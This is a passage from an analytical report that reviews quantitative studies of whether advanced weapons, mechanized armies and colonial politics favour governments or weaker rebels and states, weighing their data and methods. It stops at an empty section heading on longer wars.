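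The original study checked for such side routes and found that the instrument was not correlated with income, trade, wars or smaller military disputes. *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (Sen, Maitra and Cameron, 2023) re-ran the study for the Institute for Replication, using the original data and code, then applied three further tests.

First, they changed the index so that old weapons counted for less. In 2000, for example, a technology the country had adopted in 1999 got a weight of 1, and one it had adopted in 1900 got a weight of 1/100. The estimates stayed about the same size, although the instrument was somewhat weaker and some estimates were less statistically significant. This check matters because the original index weighted rifles and jets equally, which is its most arbitrary feature.

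Second, they dropped one country, decade or region at a time, and the result held in every case. A single bloc such as Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe is therefore unlikely to explain the whole finding. They also compared members and non-members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and found no statistically detectable difference, but the estimates for non-members were often imprecise.

The third test was less reassuring. Sen and colleagues randomly shuffled the instrument's values 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled instrument was as closely related to income, trade, wars and disputes as the real one. If the real instrument were unrelated to them, this should have happened often. It happened once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or disputes. So the instrument may well be related to these factors, which Hariri and Wingender had hoped to rule out.

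The shuffling probably exaggerates the problem. A shuffled series jumps from year to year, while the real instrument changes slowly, as income and trade do, and slow-moving series often seem related when they are not. A better test would rebuild the instrument in each round, but Sen and colleagues estimated that 1,000 rounds would take about ten days of computing. They concluded that the main findings are largely robust and that the checks on the instrument are "somewhat less clear". The correlation between advanced weapons and the survival of dictatorships therefore looks solid, and a causal effect looks likely, but the exact size of that effect is less certain.

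This evidence only partly tests Orwell's rule. Hariri and Wingender quote the rule with approval, but their index combines cheap and expensive weapons. A breech-loading rifle raises a government's score, even though Orwell thought such rifles had helped Boers and Moroccans fight for independence. The results show that governments with more advanced arsenals overall were harder to overthrow. Testing whether a weapon's price makes the difference would require separate analyses for rifles and tanks.

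Prices also complicate the rule. Scientia reports that a modern assault rifle costs the American government only about two and a half times as much as a flintlock musket did in the early 1800s. According to the University of Copenhagen, a skilled soldier could fire the flintlock two or three times a minute and hit a target at up to 75 metres. By Orwell's reasoning, the assault rifle should be among the most democratic weapons.

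### Smaller armies and the need for consent

Weapons may also have weakened subjects without being fired at them, by reducing the number of soldiers a ruler needs. This mass-army argument explains how weapons fit into von Knebel's account, in which rulers granted the vote in return for military service.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) argue that railways made armies of millions possible. For about a century afterwards, the state with the most willing soldiers had an advantage, which made rulers more dependent on ordinary men. In the late twentieth century, new weapons could deliver explosive force precisely from far away. Large armies became large targets and added less to a country's strength, so great powers cut their numbers and rulers came to depend less on ordinary men.

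Hariri and Wingender also find, in a wider set of countries, that states with more advanced arms had fewer soldiers at a given level of military spending. They argue that this changed politics most outside Western Europe, where modern weapons arrived before modern economies. In Western Europe the two developed at about the same time, so rulers became better armed while their subjects were becoming richer, better organized and more insistent on their rights.

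Hariri and Wingender call this a coercive imbalance in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, a Journal of Politics Blog post about a second study. Scientia reports that the poorest countries in 2010 had a lower income per head than the richest had in 1820, but on average had adopted as many military technologies as the rich countries had in the 1960s. Militaries generally adopt an invention faster than civilians do. The British navy ordered copper sheathing for its large warships in 1779 and had fitted it to the whole fleet by 1786, when only 3 percent of the merchant ships on Lloyd's register had it.

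In that second study, which covers 1850 to 2010, countries with a larger imbalance had lower levels of democracy, more violent repression, fewer censuses and more corrupt officials. The explanation for the last two is that a ruler who needs neither a huge army nor the taxes to pay for it has less reason to build an honest and competent administration. Colonial rule could also explain these results, since a country that became independent in 1960 might have inherited both a modern arsenal and an administration that its former rulers designed for their own benefit. Hariri and Wingender again use geography and the dates of inventions to isolate the effect of weapons, which helps, but the doubts about the first instrument also apply to this one.

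Dozens of countries became democracies between the mid-1970s and the end of the twentieth century, while armies were shrinking and precision weapons were arriving. If mass armies were the main cause of democratization, democracy should have retreated in this period. The mass-army argument could still hold if democratization would have gone further with larger armies, but that is much harder to check.

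The other difficulty is that the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that countries with more military personnel per inhabitant were less likely to become democracies. Hariri and Wingender regard this finding as complementary to their own, since a government can repress people with many soldiers as well as with good weapons. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that large armies give the people leverage. Perhaps both are true of different kinds of army, which a count of soldiers per inhabitant does not distinguish. Conscripts in a long war against a foreign enemy can demand something in return, while a large standing force in peacetime mostly gives the ruler more men to use against the population.

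### Coups

Hariri and Wingender found that advanced weapons reduced every kind of regime change they studied except military coups, which had no correlation with arms technology. Coups differ from the other kinds in that the officers who carry them out control the weapons.

Hariri and Wingender suggest that two effects cancel out. Better weapons make it easier for the army to seize power, but they also give it less reason to be dissatisfied. They quote the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who advised governments to keep officers happy with new tanks and planes: "Give them toys." In *Arms Transfers and Coups d'État*, Wang (1998) had discussed how military spending in sub-Saharan Africa might satisfy the armed forces, but might also make a coup more likely by slowing the civilian economy or strengthening the army's political position.

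The lack of correlation could mean that two real effects cancel out or that neither exists, but it does suggest a limit to what weapons can do for a ruler. Tanks were in the streets of Cairo in early 2011, but the army would not use them to save President Hosni Mubarak, who resigned that February. The index does not capture this refusal, because Egypt was as well armed when he fell as it had been the day before. Modern weapons let a ruler govern without relying on most of the population, provided that the smaller number of people who operate them stay loyal.

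### Colonies, civilians and rebels

The data cover only independent states, so they exclude the most unequal contests of the industrial age. When European armies with magazine rifles and machine guns conquered African kingdoms, their opponents were usually not members of the state system as Correlates of War defines it. Its *Data Sets* page lists such conflicts separately, as wars between a state and an opponent outside that system, so they are not among the 103. A study that included them might find that superior arms mattered more than 0.22 to 0.39 suggests. It would also have to account for Sharman's point that Europeans often won with the help of local allies.

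A more serious problem for the question of rulers and subjects is that the index counts only the government's weapons, not its opponents'. When a cheap rifle spreads, a government's score may rise by one while thousands of the same rifles reach smugglers, farmers and guerrillas. The government would then look stronger in the data even though the gap between the two sides might have narrowed. In 2011, for example, Libya's rebels had plenty of guns, but the country's score would have been the same if they had had none.

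This does not overturn the finding about resistance movements, because whether a country democratized reflects whatever weapons both sides had. But it changes what the finding means. The finding compares governments with more and less advanced weapons, whereas the question in this report is whether a weapon's arrival leaves the weaker side better or worse off than before. These two questions have nearly the same answer for a weapon that only governments can afford, but may have opposite answers for one that anyone can buy.

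Some information about rebels' weapons now exists. *Rebels' Armament Dataset (RAD) Codebook* (Mehltretter, Thurner and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for evidence on the weapons of 345 rebel groups that have fought governments since 1989, which found at least one piece of evidence for 269 of them. Most of the measures are rough. Each group gets a score from 0 to 4 for each type of weapon, where 1 means fewer than ten, 2 means dozens, 3 means hundreds and 4 means a thousand or more. If a source mentions only "a truck" of rifles, the researchers count it as hundreds. If it gives no quantity, they fill in a typical figure.

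The dates are also uncertain, because a police seizure shows that a group had weapons on that day but not how long it had held them. Mehltretter and colleagues assume up to five years. Their evidence comes from seizures, captured stores, leaks from government stockpiles and reports of weapons in battle, so a group that police and journalists missed will look less well armed than it was. A more basic limit for historical comparisons is that the data start in 1989. By then rebels in most parts of the world could get automatic rifles, so the data can't show what happened when such rifles first reached them.

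## How often the weaker side wins wars

Researchers know little about the weapons that rebels had before 1989, but they know how most wars of the last two centuries ended. If new weapons had steadily helped weaker sides, those sides should have won more often over time. In one well-known count of lopsided wars, they did. In another count, of civil wars since 1944, governments usually beat guerrillas. The two counts cover different wars and differ in how they define weakness and treat wars that nobody won.

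### Two centuries of lopsided wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger than the other. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by its number of soldiers at the start of the war. He halved the stronger side's total, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted only wars in which the halved total was at least five times the weaker side's.

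Arreguín-Toft (2001), an earlier article also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, reports that in 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers. Multiplying each country's population by its number of soldiers, then halving the US result, puts the United States ahead by about 50 to one.

Multiplying population by number of soldiers exaggerates the gap between countries, because the two tend to rise together. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its rival scores about ten times as high, which is enough to qualify even after its score is halved. Some of the 200 wars may have been much less lopsided than the threshold suggests.

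The stronger side won 71.5 percent of the wars, but its share of wins fell in each successive half-century. It won 88.2 percent in 1800–1849, 79.5 percent in 1850–1899, 65.1 percent in 1900–1949 and 48.8 percent in 1950–1999.

This doesn't show that technology came to favour the weak, because Arreguín-Toft's measure of power counts only people and soldiers. He leaves out weapons because he treats technology as something that multiplies or divides a country's power. A small country with excellent weapons therefore counts as weak. Japan beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905 with a modern army and navy, and he records both as wars that the stronger side failed to win. He records the Six-Day War of 1967 the same way, presumably because Israel's neighbours had far more people. In such cases the "weak" side may have won because it was better armed, which fits Hariri and Wingender's finding that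 superior arms could make up for inferior resources.

He also excluded a few wars in which the two sides' forces became much more equal during the fighting. The count may therefore omit some weak sides that won because a powerful ally joined them partway through.

### Strategy as an explanation

Arreguín-Toft attributes the results mainly to how the two sides' strategies interact. A strong attacker can attack the enemy's army directly or use what he calls barbarism, systematic violations of the laws of war such as killing civilians. A weak defender can meet the attack head-on or wage guerrilla war, avoiding battle and wearing down the attacker's will to continue.

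If both sides fight directly, the stronger side should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. It should also win if it uses barbarism against guerrillas, because this destroys the civilian support they depend on. But when one side fights directly and the other does not, the war drags on, and voters or rival elites in the stronger country eventually lose patience. Arreguín-Toft thinks such mismatches became more common after 1945. The great powers were building tank armies for a war in Europe, while rebels in countries such as Algeria and Cuba were copying Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China.

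The results support the basic idea. Stronger sides won 76 percent of the wars in which the strategies matched, but 37 percent of those in which they were mismatched. Wars with mismatched strategies lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others.

But mismatches explain little of the trend. They rose from 5.9 percent of wars in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 percent after 1950. If a mismatch always lowered the stronger side's chance of winning by the same 39 points, this rise would have reduced its overall success rate by about six points, but the rate fell by 39. The rest of the decline came from wars with matching strategies, which the stronger side should win under Arreguín-Toft's theory. In the article's list of cases, the stronger side won 28 of 30 such wars that began before 1850, but only 18 of 30 that began from 1950 on.

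The list also marks the Vietnam War as a case of matching strategies, although he writes in the same article that he coded it as a mismatch. Counting it as a mismatch would help his theory only slightly, by making the later figure 18 of 29.

A more basic problem is that commanders do not choose strategies at random. Arreguín-Toft says that guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to support them. A movement that has both is more likely to choose guerrilla war, and might have been hard to defeat whatever strategy it chose. He also groups his results only by whether the two sides' strategies matched, so they don't show how often guerrillas lost to an army that attacked civilians.

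Arreguín-Toft considers the spread of modern small arms as a rival explanation. He grants that it might account for the trend, but thinks it does less to explain why strong sides lose at all. He also tested whether outside help to the weaker side could explain his results and found that it could not, because even weak sides without such help were about three times as likely to avoid defeat in a mismatched war as in a matched one. This does not rule out an effect of small arms, since a movement without a foreign patron can still buy, steal or smuggle rifles.

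Weapons may also affect outcomes by changing which strategies weaker sides can choose. Guerrillas need guns that are light, reliable and easy to hide, and cheaper guns of this kind would let more movements choose guerrilla war. In that case, Arreguín-Toft's explanation and the small-arms explanation could both be right. Other scholars point to the mechanization of strong armies or the changing politics of colonial rule.

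### Three ways of fighting a civil war

Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, took a different approach, sorting 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004 by the weapons that each side used in the first year. By a "technology of rebellion" they mean a way of fighting, not a particular invention. They distinguish three:

- Conventional war, in which both sides have artillery and armoured vehicles and usually fight along clear front lines. The war in Bosnia is an example.
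- Irregular war, their term for guerrilla war, in which the government has heavy weapons but the rebels have only light ones and avoid open battle. Peru's war in the 1980s and 1990s is an example.
- Symmetric non-conventional war, in which neither side uses heavy weapons. Such wars usually break out where the state is very weak or has collapsed, as in Congo-Brazzaville in the 1990s.

Irregular, or guerrilla, wars made up 66 percent of the civil wars that began during the Cold War, but only 26 percent of those that began from 1991 on. Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the earlier dominance of guerrilla war largely to the United States and the Soviet Union, which armed both governments and rebels but helped the rebels more. Their support enabled many rebel groups that had been too weak to start a war to do so, although these groups were still much weaker than the government.

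The support included weapons, money and advisers, but Kalyvas and Balcells think beliefs and military doctrine mattered too. Thousands of activists trained in Soviet-funded camps and universities, where they met revolutionaries from other countries. They believed radical change was possible and learned from Mao and Che Guevara how a small, disciplined party could win control of the countryside. Kalyvas and Balcells estimate that a civil war had an 84 percent chance of being irregular if the main rebels were Marxist, compared with 46 percent if they were not.

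The Soviet collapse cut off insurgents' funding and discredited their ideology. Guerrilla wars in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique ended as a direct result, according to Kalyvas and Balcells. Colombia's FARC, which had never depended on the superpowers, kept fighting.

The end of the Cold War also weakened many governments. Where states such as Yugoslavia broke up, rival factions inherited parts of a regular army and fought conventional wars. In parts of Africa, governments that lost their foreign aid could no longer deter even badly organized militias.

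### Who wins guerrilla wars

Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) found in *Does Warfare Matter?* that governments won 66 percent of the irregular wars they studied, rebels won 11 percent, and 22 percent ended in draws. Rebels won about 40 percent of the conventional wars and governments won 38 percent. Half of the symmetric non-conventional wars ended in draws.

This contradicts the common idea that guerrilla war is the best strategy for the weaker side. Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that people have confused lasting a long time with winning. Irregular wars lasted 113 months on average, almost three times as long as conventional ones, and famous rebel victories in China, Cuba and Vietnam made guerrilla war look more successful than it was.

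Rebels with tanks and artillery win more often than guerrillas largely because they are stronger. They are often nearly as strong as the government, perhaps because part of its army has joined them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that guerrillas would have done better to fight conventionally, and a small band that tried would probably be destroyed.

The results on who wins are also less secure than those on how long wars last. Balcells and Kalyvas repeated the analysis on a second dataset, covering 1946 to 2008 and including smaller conflicts. Governments were again less likely to win conventional wars than irregular ones, but the higher rate of rebel victory in conventional wars was no longer statistically significant.

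In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, the working paper *Does Warfare Matter?* (2012), Balcells and Kalyvas wrote that conventional wars were more likely to end in draws. In the published abstract, they wrote that such wars were more likely to end in rebel victories. Rebels won about 20 percent of irregular wars and about 30 percent of conventional ones in the working paper, compared with 11 and about 40 percent in the published article. Balcells and Kalyvas probably reclassified some wars between the two versions. With fewer than 80 irregular wars, reclassifying about seven would be enough to move the rebels' share from 20 to 11 percent.

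The share of irregular wars that governments won hardly changed, from 64 to 66 percent. The claim that governments usually beat guerrillas is therefore more reliable than any precise figure for how often guerrillas win.

The contrast with Arreguín-Toft comes partly from the choice of wars. His 2001 list has 44 wars that began in 1950 or later and have a recorded outcome, and the stronger side failed to win 23 of them. Eight of the 23 were wars against colonial rule, such as those in Algeria and Mozambique, and six were wars between states. The main dataset that Balcells and Kalyvas used leaves out both kinds. A colonial power could also withdraw, which a government fighting rebels in its own country can't do, so rebels may well have done better against colonial powers.

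### Wars that nobody wins

The rest of the contrast depends largely on how each study counts draws. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates, and wars still going on when he finished the list, as losses for the stronger side. Balcells and Kalyvas gave draws their own category. *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)* (Aronson, Huth and colleagues, 2015) also has a category for draws but defines it differently. A war in which the rebels captured the capital would be classified the same way in all three studies, but less decisive endings would not.

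| How the war ends | Arreguín-Toft | Balcells and Kalyvas | Aronson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fighting stops, the rebels could still fight, and the government concedes nothing | Stalemate, so a loss for the stronger side | Government victory | Draw |
| The government grants some demands, such as regional autonomy | No fixed rule | Draw | Favourable to the rebels |

The same ceasefire could therefore count as a defeat for the government in one dataset and a victory in another. Arreguín-Toft also treated compromises differently from case to case. He wrote that conciliation affected the outcome of both Britain's war in Cyprus and the Moro conflict in the Philippines, but he scored only the Moro conflict as a win for the stronger side.

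The published figures for irregular wars show how much the choice matters. Imagine 99 such wars, of which governments won 66, rebels won 11 and 22 were draws. The weaker side's success rate could then be any of the following:

- 11 percent, if only outright victories count (11 of 99).
- 14 percent, if we leave out the draws (11 of 77).
- 22 percent, if a draw counts as half a victory (22 of 99).
- 33 percent, if a draw counts as a victory for the weak, as in Arreguín-Toft's scoring (33 of 99).

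The highest figure is three times the lowest, although both describe the same wars. Arreguín-Toft's rule gives about 36 percent with the working paper's figures, close to the 33 percent with the published ones. His rule counts a draw the same as a rebel victory, which hides the disagreement between the two versions.

Neither extreme is obviously wrong. A rebel group that wins autonomy for its region has done much better than one that the army has destroyed, so counting its war as a failure would understate what it achieved. But counting it as a victory would suggest that weak groups regularly overthrow governments, which they don't. The low figure is the better guide to how often technology helps the weak to *win*, and the high figure to how often the strong fail to get their way.

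Arreguín-Toft finds that the stronger side's share of victories fell from 88 to 49 percent of all wars. Counting some wars as draws does not change that decline, but it means the weaker side did not necessarily win the other 51 percent. The Korean War ended in 1953 close to where it had begun. The 1965 war over Kashmir, the Israeli-Egyptian war of 1969–1970 and the Chinese-Vietnamese border fighting of 1985–1987 were also inconclusive. If we treat these four as draws, the weaker side won at most 19 of the 44 wars from 1950 on, or 43 percent.

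A war's recorded outcome also depends on when it is scored. Arreguín-Toft scored the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka, which he dated to 1983–1990, as a war that the government had not won, but the army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, as Aronson and colleagues recount. Conversely, he must have scored the American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as victories for the stronger side, because his four half-century periods contain 141 such victories in 198 wars, while his overall rate, which includes those two wars, implies 143 in 200. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

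### Cheap rifles and strong rebels

Assault rifles are the obvious candidate for a technology that helped weaker actors after 1945. They are cheap, simple and easy to carry, and guerrillas have used them around the world. The Soviet army adopted the best known, the AK-47, in 1949.

Assault rifles could explain at most the last part of the decline that Arreguín-Toft found. The stronger side's success rate fell by 23 percentage points between the first half of the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, before assault rifles were widely available, and by another 16 points after that. Other changes after 1945 would also have contributed to the later fall. Earlier rifles might explain some of the earlier fall, as Orwell would have expected, but many of the stronger side's defeats before 1950 came in wars between states, in which both sides had regular armies.

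Guerrilla wars became rarer after the Cold War, even though cheap weapons from the former Soviet republics spread after 1991. According to Kalyvas and Balcells's figures, 67 irregular wars began from 1944 to 1990, or about 1.4 a year, and 12 began in the next 14 years, or about 0.9 a year. This suggests that guerrillas relied more on sponsors, training and ideology than on cheap guns. It is only rough evidence, because the Soviet collapse changed all of these things at about the same time.

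Wars between lightly armed forces, known as symmetric non-conventional wars, became more common. Six began between 1944 and 1990, and 12 between 1991 and 2004. Cheap rifles may have mattered more in these wars, since a militia with little else can seriously threaten a government that has no working army. Kalyvas and Balcells put more weight on weak governments, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

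Figures on the supply of rifles would help, but none of these datasets records what a rifle cost or how many the rebels had. Kalyvas and Balcells report that international arms sales fell by 55 percent between 1986 and 1995. That total covers tanks, aircraft and small arms, and it could easily have fallen while old rifles passed from one war to the next.

The evidence on the number of rebels is better. Aronson and colleagues estimated the armed strength of 247 rebel groups for each year between 1975 and 2014 in which they fought and at least 25 people died in battle. They also scored each group's access to shelter inside the country: 0 if it had no safe place to stay, 1 if it had bases or villages that were under attack, and 2 if its enemies mostly left its bases alone.

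Rebels rarely won outright, and most insurgencies ended without concessions to them. Groups with secure shelter were much less likely to be defeated, but they seldom won concessions unless they also had large forces. The most successful groups combined guerrilla attacks with conventional operations, as the Taliban did when they captured the Afghan city of Kunduz and held it for fifteen days.

Aronson and colleagues also found that, among conflicts lasting at least a year, longer ones did not end better for the rebels. This is evidence against the idea that time favours the weaker side. Arreguín-Toft could reply that his argument is mainly about countries fighting abroad whose voters lose patience, whereas most of these governments were fighting on their own territory.

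The estimates have weaknesses. The researchers often had to fill in missing years from the nearest known figures. Success may also attract recruits, in which case large forces would be partly a result of winning.

They found similar results when they looked only at guerrilla wars, in which the rebels used nothing heavier than a person could carry. Both successful and unsuccessful groups had light weapons, so having rifles can't explain which ones succeeded. It might explain why so many groups were able to fight at all, but a dataset that includes only groups already at war can't be used to test this.

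## Mechanized armies against insurgents

Insurgents mostly carry similar light weapons, but the armies they fight differ much more. Since the First World War, governments have put many soldiers into trucks, armoured vehicles and helicopters, which insurgents seldom own. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) argues that these machines have mostly hurt the side that has them, and that mechanization is the main reason states beat insurgents less often than they did in the nineteenth century.

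### Two centuries of guerrilla wars

Lyall and Wilson collected 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. They counted a war only if at least 1,000 people died in battle and each side suffered at least 100 casualties. The non-state side also had to fight as guerrillas and try to win over part of the population. A war fought only partly as a guerrilla war, such as Vietnam, counted if its guerrilla phase was longer than the rest. They excluded wars still unresolved at the start of 2006. About half of the cases came from four existing datasets, but three of these mainly cover the years after 1945, so Lyall and Wilson searched military encyclopedias for earlier wars.

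They selected wars by how the weaker side fought because different factors may decide guerrilla wars and wars between regular armies. Arreguín-Toft's list of lopsided wars, in which strong sides also won less often over time, includes both kinds.

Each war has one of three outcomes. The incumbent wins if it destroys the insurgents' organization or if the war ends without political concessions. It draws if it grants some but not all demands, as Colombia did when the M-19 guerrillas disarmed and became a political party, or as Djibouti did when it gave two rebel leaders seats in the cabinet. It loses if it concedes nearly everything, as Britain did in Aden in 1967 and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. The line between a win and a draw is hard to apply consistently. Lyall and Wilson list the second Boer War as a British victory, yet the peace treaty of 1902 promised the Boers eventual self-government,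 and they had it by 1907.

Great powers won about 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 percent after it. Other states won 80 percent before and 33 percent after. Lyall and Wilson use this similarity to show that the decline isn't only due to the many weak states created when the colonial empires broke up. The wars that states didn't win include draws, so insurgents got most of what they wanted in fewer than 60 percent of the later wars against great powers and fewer than 67 percent of those against other states.

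### Armies that lived off the land

Until the First World War, according to Lyall and Wilson, armies consisted mostly of infantry and got most of their food, water and fodder from local people by buying, requisitioning or looting. This was often brutal, but it taught soldiers who owned the grain, who resented the owners and what language people spoke. With that knowledge, an army could punish people who helped insurgents and reward those who did not, instead of treating a whole district alike. It could also split the insurgents and recruit locals to fight them.

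An army with vehicles needs fuel, spare parts and ammunition that villages can't provide. Convoys bring these from outside, so the soldiers no longer have to deal with residents. More of them drive, repair and guard machines, and fewer walk through villages. Lyall and Wilson call the result "information starvation". The army can't tell insurgents from their neighbours, which Kalyvas had earlier named the identification problem. The insurgents carry on if the army holds back, but if it strikes anyway, it often hits the wrong people and gives their relatives a reason to join the insurgents.

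This argument concerns both supply and vehicles, and supply changed first. Lyall and Wilson note that in the 1870s leading European powers began to supply distant armies by rail and steamship, through depots that reduced their dependence on local people. Incumbents' success had peaked between 1850 and 1875. The railways that let armies grow into the millions may therefore also have begun to separate them from the villages they occupied, some forty years before tanks existed. Most of the decline came later, though, since incumbents still won about four in five wars over the period before 1914.

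### Testing the argument

Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization by the number of soldiers per motor vehicle in a state's standing army, so a lower number means more mechanization. They then sorted armies into quartiles, from least to most mechanized. Small errors in counting vehicles usually don't change an army's quartile, but sorting ignores differences in mechanization within each quartile.

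A bigger weakness is that the ratio describes the whole army rather than the force that fought the insurgents. A great power that keeps its tanks in Europe and sends infantry to a colony gets the same score as one that sends the tanks. Lyall and Wilson could reply that an army's overall structure shapes how even its infantry trains and gets supplies, but that is a looser claim than one about soldiers in vehicles.

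Lyall and Wilson tested the argument both across the two centuries and within each era. The tests within eras matter more because nationalism, literacy and the number of independent states all grew alongside mechanization, so comparing 1850 with 1950 can't separate their effects. Comparing wars since 1918 with one another removes much of that problem. Lyall and Wilson found that incumbents were more likely to lose if they had more mechanized armies, were foreign occupiers, or faced opponents with outside support. They found only partial support for explanations based on the incumbent's power or type of government, and none for the belief that rough terrain helps insurgents.

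The size of the mechanization effect is much less certain than its direction. Lyall and Wilson convert their estimates into percentage changes in an incumbent's chance of winning, and some of the intervals around those changes run past minus 100 percent, which is impossible because a chance cannot fall below zero. Such values usually appear because the standard method adds and subtracts the same margin on both sides of the estimate and ignores this limit. For example, an estimated fall of 70 percent with a margin of 50 points gives an interval from minus 20 to minus 120. The sensible reading is that the chance probably fell, by an amount that could be modest or nearly total. The impossible values are neither evidence of a catastrophic effect nor a reason to discard the estimate.

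In the raw figures, great powers' success rate fell by 41 percentage points, compared with 47 for other states, and remained slightly higher afterwards. If vehicles were the main cause of the decline, the great powers' rate should have fallen more, because they had the industry to build tanks and trucks in large numbers and most other states did not. This doesn't refute Lyall and Wilson, because great powers also had more money and men to make up for any harm the vehicles did. But it means that Lyall and Wilson's conclusion depends heavily on how well the statistics adjust for such advantages.

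### Helicopters

Helicopters seem to be the clearest case of a machine that keeps soldiers away from residents. In Lyall and Wilson's data, incumbents who used helicopters won 4 of 32 wars (about 13 percent), compared with 41 of 103 (40 percent) for those who did not.

But governments usually send helicopters to wars that are already going badly. Helicopters are expensive to buy and hard to maintain, so a government that is crushing a small revolt has little reason to use them. Governments send them when insurgents hold mountains or jungle that trucks can't reach, when the war has dragged on, or when roads have become too dangerous. Foreign patrons are also more likely to supply helicopters to a friendly government that is in trouble. Governments with helicopters would therefore lose more often even if the helicopters did nothing to cause their defeat.

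A made-up example shows how much of the gap this could explain. Suppose that 45 of the 135 wars were hard, with a 10 percent chance of victory, and the other 90 were easier, with a 45 percent chance. Suppose also that helicopters made no difference and that all 32 wars in which governments used them were hard. The expected number of victories would then be about 3 in those 32 wars and about 42 in the other 103, which is almost exactly what happened. But this assumes extreme selection. If only half of the helicopter wars had been hard, the expected number would be about 9 instead of the actual 4. Something other than selection would have to explain the difference, though with only 32 wars, bad luck could explain some of it.

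So the comparison is consistent with helicopters doing serious harm, a little harm or none. Data on how each war was going just before the helicopters arrived, such as how much territory the insurgents held, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

### Two American divisions in Iraq

Lyall and Wilson also looked for evidence of the mechanism by comparing how two US Army divisions gathered intelligence in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had many tanks and other armoured vehicles, while the 101st Airborne Division had few. Because both belonged to the same army and fought in the same war over the same period, this removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons across 286 wars. The 101st learned more from the population, as the theory predicts. Lyall and Wilson present this only as a check that the mechanism is plausible.

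But the divisions differed in other ways. The 4th occupied the area around Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where many people had lost jobs and status when he fell, while the 101st was based in Mosul. Their commanders also had different ideas about how to treat Iraqis. And the 101st was an air-assault division that relied on a very large fleet of helicopters to move its infantry. It was still the better informed division, which is odd if helicopters isolate soldiers from civilians.

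Other units from the same period fit the theory less well. The 1st Armored Division worked closely with residents despite its tanks, while the lightly equipped 82nd Airborne Division failed to adapt to this approach.

### The revolts that nobody recorded

Of the 286 insurgencies, 105 date from before 1900. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that this is surely an undercount, especially of wars in which the state destroyed the insurgents along with their society. They add that including the missing wars would only strengthen the contrast between the centuries, since the state won them.

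That is right about the trend, although the effect is small. If incumbents won 80 percent of the 105 known wars and all of another 50 that nobody recorded, their success rate before 1900 would rise from 80 to about 86 percent. The data could also be missing wars that insurgents won. If a colonial governor gave in to a tax revolt before it had killed 1,000 people, the revolt is not in the data. If such retreats were common, the recorded nineteenth-century success rate for incumbents is too high.

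The missing wars are a bigger problem for the explanation. Lyall and Wilson believe that armies living off the land won because they knew whom to punish. An army that wipes out a people does not need to know which of them are rebels. The more such wars belong in the data, the larger the share of nineteenth-century victories that owed little or nothing to local knowledge.

The rule requiring at least 100 casualties on each side causes a similar problem. It excludes campaigns in which colonial troops with machine guns killed thousands and lost only a few dozen men. Governments won these campaigns with industrial weapons, so a dataset that includes few of them will make new military technology look less useful to incumbents than it was. Hariri and Wingender's count of wars between states also misses many of these campaigns, including some of the most lopsided victories of the period.

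### The end of colonial rule

The political position of incumbents changed as much as their equipment between the 1870s and the 1970s. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) attributes the decline in their success against insurgents to the loss of political advantages that colonial powers once had over the people they ruled. He disputes explanations based on how the state's army is organized, such as Lyall and Wilson's, and those based on deadlier or more determined insurgents.

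A colonial government in the 1880s could offer a chief land, a title and protection from rivals, and the chief could expect the same government to be there decades later to keep its word. By the 1950s, many people in the colonies expected the Europeans to leave, so anyone who informed for them had to consider how the next government would treat informers. An army could lose its sources this way whether its soldiers arrived in trucks or on foot. Sharman's argument that Europeans expanded with the help of local allies fits this explanation, since an empire that needed allies to conquer a territory would struggle to hold it once it could no longer attract them.

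Portugal's colonial wars help distinguish the two explanations, though one case can't settle the matter. Portugal fought from the early 1960s in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea, largely with light infantry, and gave up all three after a military coup in Lisbon in 1974. MacDonald's account would lead us to expect this outcome for a colonial power in that period. Lyall and Wilson's account implies better odds for a lightly equipped army, but also worse odds for occupiers.

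Governments that fight on their own territory provide better evidence. In the guerrilla wars that Balcells and Kalyvas studied, which exclude wars against colonial rule, heavily armed governments won 66 percent of the time. This supports MacDonald's view, because the incumbents who did badly after 1944 seem to have been disproportionately colonial.

The two datasets still disagree by more than colonial wars can easily explain. Even if governments at home won 66 percent of their wars and colonial powers won none, nearly half of the wars would have to be colonial to bring the overall success rate since 1918 down to the 35 percent or so in Lyall and Wilson's data. The studies also start at different dates and define guerrilla war differently. Lyall and Wilson include wars that later turned conventional if the guerrilla phase was longer, and insurgents usually reach a conventional phase only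 when they are doing well.

The colonial explanation could also account for part of the fall from 80 to 33 percent among lesser powers, because the group's members changed so much. Before 1914 it included Spain, Portugal, the Netherlands and the Ottoman Empire, all of which ruled over foreign peoples. After 1945 it consisted increasingly of new states fighting their own citizens. This explanation differs from MacDonald's, but it likewise weakens the inference that tanks caused the fall.

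Lyall and Wilson's results are consistent with both explanations. Occupiers lost more often even when the analysis controlled for mechanization, and mechanization still mattered when the analysis controlled for occupation. But the two effects are hard to separate because the most mechanized armies of the twentieth century, those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, were also the ones most often fighting far from home. Few heavily mechanized armies fought at home in similar circumstances.

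### Longer wars

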